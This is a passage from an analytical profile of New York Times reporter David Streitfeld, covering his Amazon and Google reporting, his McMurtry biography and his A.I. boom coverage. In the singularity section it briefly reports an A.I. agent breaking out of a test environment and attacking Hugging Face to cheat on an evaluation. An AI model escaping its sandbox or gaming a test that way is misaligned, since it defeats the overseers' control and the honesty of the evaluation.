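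Vaccari wrote afterwards, in a passage GeekWire quoted, that nobody had forced her to work as she did: "I chose it and it sucked at the time." She had also been studying for a business degree and going through a breakup, according to Business Insider's *Amazon just fired back all guns blazing at the NYT's scathing report*. The Times article quoted her as saying, "I did whatever I could to make them successful," and described her as having absorbed the company's priorities. It did not claim that a manager had ordered her to stay awake. So she did go days without sleep, but the article should have told readers what else was keeping her busy.

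Carney also complained that Kantor had misled Amazon and had never asked it to check the dozen or so negative anecdotes from named sources. Her emails give some support to both sides. iMediaEthics' *Amazon's Jay Carney Criticizes Times coverage, NYT Responds* reported that she had written that she did not expect the article to be "a stack of negative anecdotes from ex-Amazonians," but Baquet said she had also told Amazon fairly early that it would cover worker complaints. Carney had the better case on whether the reporters should have checked the anecdotes with Amazon. Baquet replied that Amazon mostly had no record of the conversations the workers described, and that many conversations at work are not recorded. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the reporters would not ask. The journalist Glenn Fleishman joked in a piece excerpted by Poynter (2015) that Amazon would have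 refused to discuss personnel matters on the record, but Amazon did discuss them two months later.

The strongest later evidence concerns the ranking of employees. In 2021 The Seattle Times obtained internal documents showing that Amazon aimed to lose 6% of its office staff each year, a target it called "unregretted attrition." Amazon advised managers of more than 50 people to rate 5% of them "least effective." The company said it had never ranked employees against one another, but did not dispute that the documents described its policies. The documents support Streitfeld's basic description of the system, but they date from several years after "Inside Amazon" and cannot confirm every detail of how it worked in 2015.

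*In Defense of The New York Times*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, concluded that the article "almost certainly got various details" wrong but described the workplace broadly correctly. That conclusion seems about right based on what is now public.

### How Google kept its messages out of court

Streitfeld had much better evidence for his November 2024 article on Google, which San Jose Inside also ran as *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*. He drew on testimony and hundreds of documents and exhibits from three antitrust cases. Epic Games, a video game company, brought one in California. The Justice Department brought the other two, over internet search in Washington and advertising technology in Virginia.

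The article begins with a confidential memo from late 2008, when Google was facing antitrust scrutiny over an advertising deal with Yahoo. In the memo, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and Bill Coughran, an engineering executive, told employees to "think twice" before writing to one another about "hot topics." Google also changed its instant messaging to delete conversations the next day unless someone chose to keep them.

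A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, normally through a legal hold, which suspends deletion. Google left instant messages out of its automatic holds. Employees involved in a lawsuit had to turn on their own chat history, and the trial evidence suggested that few did. Some employees called unrecorded chats "Vegas." In 2021, when an employee asked to keep a record "for memory purposes," an executive told the group to leave history off.

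Google also taught its staff which words to avoid. A 2011 memo called "Antitrust Basics for Search Team" advised against metaphors from war or sports and against terms such as "market share" and "dominance." A later tutorial discouraged "putting products in the hands of new customers," in case someone took it to mean denying consumers a choice.

Google also encouraged employees to label documents as privileged and add a lawyer to the recipients even when they had no legal question, a practice one of its own lawyers called "fake privilege." Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold communications made to get legal advice, but copying in a lawyer does not by itself make a message privileged. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, followed this practice in a 2018 email about a nonlegal matter, and Google withheld the email until Epic challenged it.

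All three judges criticized the company. James Donato, in the Epic case, found "an ingrained systemic culture of suppression of relevant evidence within Google." Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising case, said at a hearing that "an awful lot of evidence has likely been destroyed." Amit Mehta, in the search case, was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. However, Mehta did not punish Google for this. He did not need the missing messages to rule in August 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly.

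Google told Streitfeld that it took its duty to preserve documents seriously and had produced millions of them in the Justice Department cases. Walker testified that before Google was ten years old, its employees were each producing 13 times as many emails as employees at an average company. That volume is a reasonable motive for deleting messages, but it does not explain the lists of forbidden words. Google also argued that the government had not shown that the lost chats mattered. The government replied that it could not do so because Google had deleted them, and it asked Brinkema to presume that they were unfavorable to Google. This remedy is meant to keep a party from benefiting from destroying evidence.

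Google's opponents chose many of the exhibits, so the article probably includes the most embarrassing ones. But the exhibits were the company's own words, written at the time, so Google could hardly dismiss them as the complaints of former employees. Critics of the iEconomy series had objected that the Times was singling out one company. Streitfeld avoided that objection by reporting that the Federal Trade Commission had accused executives at Amazon and the supermarket chain Albertsons of making business messages disappear. Amazon called the accusation "baseless and irresponsible." In 2023 Google began saving chats by default, and some employees responded by setting up a WhatsApp group.

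### A technology reporter who uses little technology

Streitfeld had explained his attitude to such companies in a Times essay of July 18, 2018, "When a Tech Reporter Doesn't Use Much Tech." He complained that the industry had persuaded people that only those who loved its products were fit to cover it. "We don't think that crooks make the best crime reporters," he wrote. He was inspired by four novelists who used little technology themselves: Philip K. Dick, Ursula K. Le Guin, Don DeLillo and Barry Malzberg. He thought they had predicted technology's effects on society "better than any of the geniuses in Silicon Valley," and he quoted DeLillo's remark that "what technology can do becomes what we need it to do."

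The first part of this is sound. A reporter who loves a product has a reason to excuse the company that makes it, and the Google article required someone who could read court exhibits, whether or not they enjoyed Google's chat service. The comparison with crime reporters is less convincing, since using a phone is not a crime and nearly all of Streitfeld's readers use one.

The claim about novelists is harder to test. Readers remember the predictions that came true, but Dick also wrote about colonies on Mars and people who could foresee murders, neither of which exists. The makers of technology have sometimes been right too, as Bezos was in 1995 about how big his bookstore would become. Perhaps novelists are better than founders at imagining how products will affect people, but worse at predicting which ones people will buy.

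A reporter who keeps his distance from the products may miss why people like them, and Streitfeld's Hachette coverage is the best example. As a buyer of antiquarian books, he was not the customer who most wanted a $9.99 e-book, and Sullivan found that his stories left out people who thought Amazon had helped readers. He was also much closer to Amazon's opponents in that dispute than to Amazon. He quoted Le Guin against the company in 2014 and later named her as one of the writers who inspired him.

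### The interview books and *Western Star*

Streitfeld has also edited books of interviews with two of those four novelists, Dick and Le Guin. They are among six volumes he has edited for Melville House's "Last Interview" series, each collecting conversations with one writer. The volumes on Gabriel García Márquez and Dick came out in 2015, followed by J. D. Salinger in 2016, Hunter S. Thompson and David Foster Wallace in 2018, and Le Guin in 2019. The García Márquez volume includes two interviews by Streitfeld. The Dick volume runs from Dick's first published interview to one from the day before his fatal stroke.

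Streitfeld's first biography, *Western Star: The Life and Legends of Larry McMurtry*, came out on March 24, 2026. McMurtry, who died in 2021, wrote *Lonesome Dove* and *The Last Picture Show* and shared an Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*. He was also a bookseller and filled his small hometown of Archer City, Texas, with secondhand books. In *Western Star*, Moore (2026) retold the story of a young woman who moved there from Tucson to work in his shop because he made her laugh. "He had all the gossip about everyone," she told Streitfeld.

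Streitfeld and McMurtry were friends for many years, the kind of attachment to a subject that Streitfeld distrusted in technology reporters. Reviewers mostly thought he handled it well. One, excerpted on Book Marks, called the book "the rare authorized biography that keeps its subject at arm's length." Texas Observer (2026) praised it as "masterfully paced and carefully researched." Kirkus Reviews (2025) found that it moved back and forth a good deal but gave a "revealing portrait" of McMurtry, including his faults.

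Reviewers disagreed about how complete Streitfeld's biography of McMurtry was. Meyer (2026), a former Washington Post reporter, called it the first definitive biography in the review *Western Star*. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Western Star*, found it "entertaining and distinctive" but said that Streitfeld had given up comprehensiveness to concentrate on McMurtry's fascination with the West. In an interview with Rice (2026), *'He loved Texas and he hated it'*, Streitfeld stopped short of ranking his friend's best-known novel, *Lonesome Dove*, among the great American novels, but called it "certainly the great Texas novel."

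## Reporting on the A.I. boom, 2023 to 2026

The A.I. boom, a surge of investment in artificial intelligence, came after OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, Streitfeld wrote about the boom by relating it to the singularity, a much older idea.

### The singularity in 2023 and 2026

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes impossible to foresee. The prediction depends on the idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an improved version of itself, which could do the same again, possibly faster each time. Streitfeld (2023), in *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here*, wrote that centuries of progress could then happen in years or even months. He also described a version in which people would add a computer's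 processing power to their own intelligence.

He traced the idea to the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who spoke of it in the 1950s, and to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on the German Enigma code. Good wrote in 1964 that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultra-intelligent machine." Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the idea's best-known champion, expected that computers would be indistinguishable from humans by the end of the 2020s and that people would merge with them fifteen years later. Kurzweil would be 97 by then, and was taking vitamins and supplements to live that long.

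Streitfeld reported both high hopes and fears about A.I. from people in the industry. Sundar Pichai of Google called A.I. more profound than fire or electricity, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it to make a lot of people rich. Elon Musk predicted "an age of abundance" but also saw "some chance" that A.I. "destroys humanity." Altman thought Musk might be right. He had just signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from A.I. with pandemics and nuclear war.

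Streitfeld himself compared this to companies selling self-driving cars with a warning that the car might blow up before it reached Walmart. The comparison is funny and mostly fair, since the people giving the warning were also selling the product. If anything, it is too mild, because an exploding car mainly harms whoever chose to ride in it. Altman and some colleagues had also written that they kept going because stopping the technology would take "something like a global surveillance regime," and because others would build it if they did not. That is a real reason for a worried company to continue, but all of its competitors can give the same reason.

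The skeptics in the article mostly objected that the singularity was religion in disguise. Rodney Brooks, a former director of M.I.T.'s artificial intelligence laboratory, said that believers wanted "eternal life without the inconvenience of having to believe in God." Jerry Kaplan, an A.I. entrepreneur, had doubted self-driving cars and cryptocurrency, but he had come round to A.I. and thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were at least "a singularity," if not the singularity.

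Rylan Schaeffer, a doctoral student at Stanford, raised a more technical objection. Researchers had reported that some abilities were missing in small language models and appeared suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and two colleagues concluded that these "emergent abilities" were a mirage caused by the way researchers measured them. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

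Streitfeld overstated the finding when he wrote that researchers were, in effect, seeing what they wanted to see. The larger model in the example is better at arithmetic, and the test only exaggerates how abruptly it improved. Schaeffer's result was a good reason to doubt sudden jumps, but it gave little reason to think the models would stop improving, and they continued to improve.

In closing, Streitfeld observed that the people getting rich from A.I. were mostly rich already, and that Microsoft's market value had risen by half a trillion dollars that year. The novelist Charles Stross told him that the real promise of A.I. was that corporations could replace slow, expensive people with software. Streitfeld agreed that this was possible, writing that the singularity might still be a cosmic event but might first appear as "a tool to slash corporate America's head count."

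Few journalists expected more than that in 2023. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* rated the threat as "minimal," arguing that experts could not credibly date the singularity when they were unable to predict the next month. It also suggested that a machine capable of bringing about the singularity might need quantum computing or nuclear fusion, both still years away, but the A.I. systems that revived the debate three years later did not need either technology.

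By the summer of 2026, several industry leaders were describing the singularity as already under way. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July, and Musk wrote much the same on X. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said the world was in its "foothills." Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. They had some evidence. OpenAI was telling officials in Washington about a model called Astra that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anthropic said its own model was already helping to build more powerful A.I.

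But the loop was not complete. Axios pointed out that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. The meaning of "singularity" had also changed. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasted Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, with the one Altman had described in a 2025 blog post, a gradual change during which daily life still seems normal. A gradual singularity is much easier to announce, because almost any new ability can count as a sign of it.

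Altman spoke days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing A.I. software, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI was able to shut it down. The distinction is sensible but not very reassuring. The A.I. companies that Streitfeld had compared to carmakers were now reporting accidents in testing, and Altman still expected the result to be "hugely positive."

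### Larry Ellison

On September 23, 2025, Streitfeld and his Times colleague Theodore Schleifer published "Larry Ellison, a Media Mogul Like No Other." Ellison, then 81, co-founded the software company Oracle in 1977 and was rich long before ChatGPT. That month, a big bet on A.I. briefly made him the world's richest person, according to The Week's *Larry Ellison*.

Ellison had become a "media mogul" only recently. His son David runs Skydance Media, which had secured an $8 billion deal for Paramount, the owner of CBS, with the help of his father's money. Fortune (2025) reported that David was also considering a bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent of CNN. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi were to hold around 45% of TikTok's American business, which was valued at about $14 billion. That stake would be worth some $6.3 billion, a modest sum for Ellison and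 his partners, but it would give them a part in running one of the country's most popular apps.

Ellison is useful for understanding the boom because his family was both gaining from A.I. and buying companies that report on it. Newspapers usually cover those two subjects separately. The Times competes with CBS for readers' attention, so it also had some interest in the purchases.

### The A.I. boom and the dot-com boom

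Late in 2025, when investors were worrying about a bubble, Streitfeld's *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom* compared the A.I. boom with the dot-com boom, which he had moved to San Francisco to cover in 1999. The crash that began in March 2000 destroyed more than $5 trillion in stock market value, and unemployment rose from 4% to 6%. He found obvious similarities in the rhetoric and extravagant valuations, but thought the differences "could lead to a distinctly different outcome."

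Streitfeld thought the main difference between the dot-com boom and the A.I. boom was who paid for them. Many dot-coms were little more than an idea and some engineers, and they failed when investors stopped giving them money. Microsoft, Google and Meta were paying for much of the A.I. boom out of large existing businesses, and he wrote that they were in no danger of collapse. Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the same point in October, saying these companies "actually have business models and profits."

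This is a strong argument that the companies will survive, but a weaker one that their shareholders will do well. Microsoft, Cisco and Intel were also profitable in 2000 and survived the crash, but their shares fell by more than half. A company can also waste a lot of money on data centers without going bankrupt, but if it then stops building them, its suppliers lose their orders.

Streitfeld's second difference was regulation. He wrote that the Trump administration was doing all it could to help A.I., whereas the Clinton administration's big move on technology was to sue Microsoft. This contrast is less convincing, because the dot-coms crashed even though they faced few regulatory barriers. The Microsoft case was about one company's abuse of a monopoly and posed little threat to internet start-ups. Clinton also signed the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their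 users post.

His figures on venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies, also need to be read with care. Internet companies received 80% of it in 2000, and A.I. start-ups received 64% in 2025. He called both a case of "putting all your eggs in one basket." The lower share in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that investors were more cautious, because venture figures leave out what Microsoft, Google and Meta spend on their own projects. By Streitfeld's account, much of the money in the A.I. boom came from those companies.

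The largest gap was in company values. Cisco, Microsoft and Intel each peaked at around $500 billion in the dot-com era, while the A.I. chipmaker Nvidia was worth more than $4.5 trillion. Streitfeld added that Nvidia and the other A.I. companies were together worth more than the entire stock market in 2000, which was worth $17 trillion. He found the difference in scale both alarming and comforting.

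Neither comparison is adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by almost 90% between 2000 and 2025, so $500 billion in 2000 is roughly $940 billion in 2025 money. Nvidia was still worth nearly five times that. But the stock market of 2000 was worth about $32 trillion in 2025 money, and the A.I. companies were probably not worth that much.

Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, was the most optimistic person in the article. He argued that a bubble needs everyone to believe that prices cannot fall, so widespread talk of a bubble showed there wasn't one. "We do not have capitulation yet," he said, meaning that the critics had not given up and joined in. Streitfeld adopted the argument in his own voice, adding "At least, not yet."

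It is a bad argument to say that widespread talk of a bubble means there isn't one, and Streitfeld's own housing stories are evidence against it. Many people were talking about a housing bubble in 2005, and prices collapsed anyway. People can suspect a bubble and keep buying because they expect to sell before prices fall.

Horowitz made a stronger argument about the technology. Early in his career he worked at Netscape, whose web browser had 90% of the market in 1996 but only 50 million users, about half of them on slow telephone connections. A network such as the internet becomes more valuable as people join it, so online shops had to wait years for enough customers. He compared A.I. to a computer, which is useful to its first owner immediately. That explains why A.I. companies could earn revenue sooner than the dot-coms did, but it doesn't show that the revenue will cover their spending.

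Horowitz also had a great deal to gain from readers believing him. Streitfeld called him "a major AI investor," but only after quoting him twice as a venture capitalist. Giuseppe Sette, who estimated that people were taking up A.I. 15 to 60 times as fast as they had taken up the internet, runs a company that sells A.I. tools to traders. In Merced, Streitfeld had asked people in the trade about their own sales, but here he asked people in the A.I. business for a forecast and included no independent skeptic to balance their views.

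His warning about fraud was more original. Homestore.com, a property listings company once worth $6 billion, paid its vendors inflated prices. The vendors used the extra money to buy ads from two media companies, which then bought ads from Homestore. Homestore counted its own returning cash as revenue, which made it appear to be growing. Prosecutors charged eleven executives with fraud.

Streitfeld compared this with the "overlapping web of deals" among A.I. companies. Some suppliers were investing in customers that then spent the money on the suppliers' products. This can be legal when the companies disclose it and the customer needs the goods, but it makes demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to find the money elsewhere. J.P. Morgan's analysts said that "some caution is warranted," but that the deals looked different from those of the dot-com era. Streitfeld did not accuse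 any A.I. company of fraud, but he wrote that the less savory parts of the dot-com years might be the most likely to return.

Horowitz readily admitted that some private valuations were wrong. "Always," he said. "That's how I stay in business." His remark fit Streitfeld's conclusion that Silicon Valley would take care of itself, boom or bust.

The article also carried a notice that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and that both companies denied the claims. The singularity article appeared before the newspaper filed the suit in December 2023, so there was no suit to disclose. The notice matters because the Times is seeking money from two of the companies at the center of the boom. It does not show that the suit affected Streitfeld's reporting, and the article offers little evidence of a grudge, since it gave so much space to an A.I. investor.

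### "People Loved the Dot-Com Boom. The A.I. Boom, Not So Much"

A few months later, on February 21, 2026, The New York Times published *People Loved the Dot-Com Boom. The A.I. Boom, Not So Much*, which shifted the subject from investors to the public. A reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, has no byline, but the article is very probably Streitfeld's. It develops a point from his late 2025 piece and repeats its comparison to the California gold rush. Anyone could go to California in 1849 or start a website in 1999, or at least imagine doing so, while starting an A.I. company requires expertise and serious funding. Most people encounter A.I. as something that has appeared in their email.

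The surveys cited in the article showed that many people were worried about A.I. More than a third of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that it would end human life on Earth. In a Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for A.I. even if the rules slowed it down. In a Pew survey, 61% wanted more control over how it was used in their own lives. Edelman, a communications firm, found that two-thirds of low-income Americans expected generative A.I. to leave people like them behind. Nearly half of those with high incomes said the same, which suggests that the worry was about more than low-paid work.

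William Quinn, a finance lecturer in Belfast who co-wrote a history of bubbles, said he could not remember "a boom with such active hostility to it." People had feared electricity and cars but were also excited by them. The article cited no poll from the 1990s, so the claim that people loved the dot-com boom rests on Quinn's knowledge of history and on the number of people who took part.

Quinn also said booms had become so frequent because money moves easily, governments have deregulated finance, and technology changes fast, which lets ordinary people speculate easily. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the A.I. boom shut them out. The public had no say in what the companies built, and few people could start a rival to OpenAI, but anyone with a brokerage account could share in the profits by buying Nvidia stock.

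Andrew Odlyzko, a scholar of investment manias, thought the old idea of a bubble no longer applied. He pointed to cryptocurrency, which has little use beyond speculation but has risen over the long term because its investors keep believing in it. "Mass psychology is now far more important than technology or economics," he said. The article concluded from this that A.I. does not have to change humanity as long as the companies can persuade people that it is succeeding.

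If faith was holding up the boom, it was evidently not the public's but that of investors and executives, who were far fewer but had much more money. Odlyzko's comparison with cryptocurrency is also limited, because a cryptocurrency has no earnings that could fall short of expectations, whereas Nvidia reports its sales every quarter.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, blamed the critics. In January he had called it "extremely hurtful" that respected people "painted a doomer narrative," meaning one in which A.I. ends in catastrophe. He believed they were inviting regulation and scaring off the investment that would make A.I. better. The article noted that Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world and did not lack investors.

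It also replied that the doomer narratives were "coming from inside the AI house." One example was Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic and had just quit to write poetry, warning that the world was "in peril." Another was Bill Gates, who told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that people would not be needed "for most things." These examples are weaker than they look, because Sharma said that the dangers were "not just from AI" and Gates was talking about work. The 2023 statement on extinction, which Altman and several of his colleagues signed, would have been a better example. Such warnings from insiders show that Huang was wrong to blame outsiders, but they don't show whether the warnings are true.

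The article's claims about the economy became outdated sooner. As evidence that "adoption has plateaued," it cited a Gallup survey in which 38% of employees said in the last quarter of 2025 that their workplace had integrated A.I., about the same as in the quarter before. Two quarters are too few to establish a plateau. The article also cited a large survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. This result was a fair answer to executives who promised immediate transformation, and it meant that the job cuts Streitfeld had imagined in 2023 had not yet reached most companies. But firms may not notice small gains, and the other 20% could include some very large employers.

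Both figures describe workplaces before the much stronger models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the end of that year. By November, Fortune reported, the chief executive of Remote, a company worth $3 billion, had told all employees to take a five-hour A.I. course or fall short in their performance reviews. One company is weak evidence of the national adoption rate. Axios noted that companies must redesign how they work before a more capable model changes much, which is a better reason to expect a delay. Slow adoption in early 2026 was therefore compatible with rapid progress in the laboratories and was not good evidence that the technology had stalled.

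The claim about public hostility has held up better. New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026) quotes the Times essayist David Wallace-Wells, who in May described Americans storming town halls over data centers and seeing the largest A.I. companies as "the new faces of American oligarchy." The February article had mentioned the same local protests and a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that A.I. could lose the "social permission" to use so much energy.

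Others simplified the article as they passed it on. Wilkins, in *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*, cited it as showing that "practically everybody" hated the boom. He added that only 3% of American A.I. users regularly paid for it in mid-2025, and suggested that the technology itself might be the problem. The figure could also be that low because the free versions were good enough. The Times article was less definite, concluding that A.I.'s future "could probably go either way." It ended with Robert Thomas, a 78-year-old retired psychologist who felt that devices were taking over his life and fantasized about punching a young tech worker. He had also asked ChatGPT to write a speech for his wife's birthday, and the speech was beautiful.

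### His own position on A.I. risk

In these articles Streitfeld does not say how likely he thinks an A.I. catastrophe is, or which laws he would support. In 2023 he described the industry's attitude to rules, calling Altman's openness to regulation "fuzzy" and writing that Silicon Valley generally considered government too slow and stupid to oversee it. In 2025 he listed the lack of regulation among the reasons the boom might last, without saying whether it was a good thing.

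He is much freer with opinions about how companies sell A.I., which he called "transcendence on demand." This fits his 2018 essay on using little technology, in which he distrusted reporters who loved the industry's products. But doubting a sales pitch does not commit him to a view on how dangerous A.I. is. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate may conclude that A.I. is fairly harmless, or that the companies are careless with something powerful.

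His colleague Kevin Roose has been more direct. In September 2026 the Times ran a column by Roose about A.I.'s dangers with "It's Time to Act" in its headline, as listed in RSS Parrot's *NYT > Technology*, an automated feed of the paper's stories. Roose is expected to argue because he is a columnist, while Streitfeld is a reporter, and A.I. is only part of his beat. On March 16, 2026, for example, Streitfeld was on the New York radio station WNYC to explain a trial in which a jury was considering whether social media is addictive.
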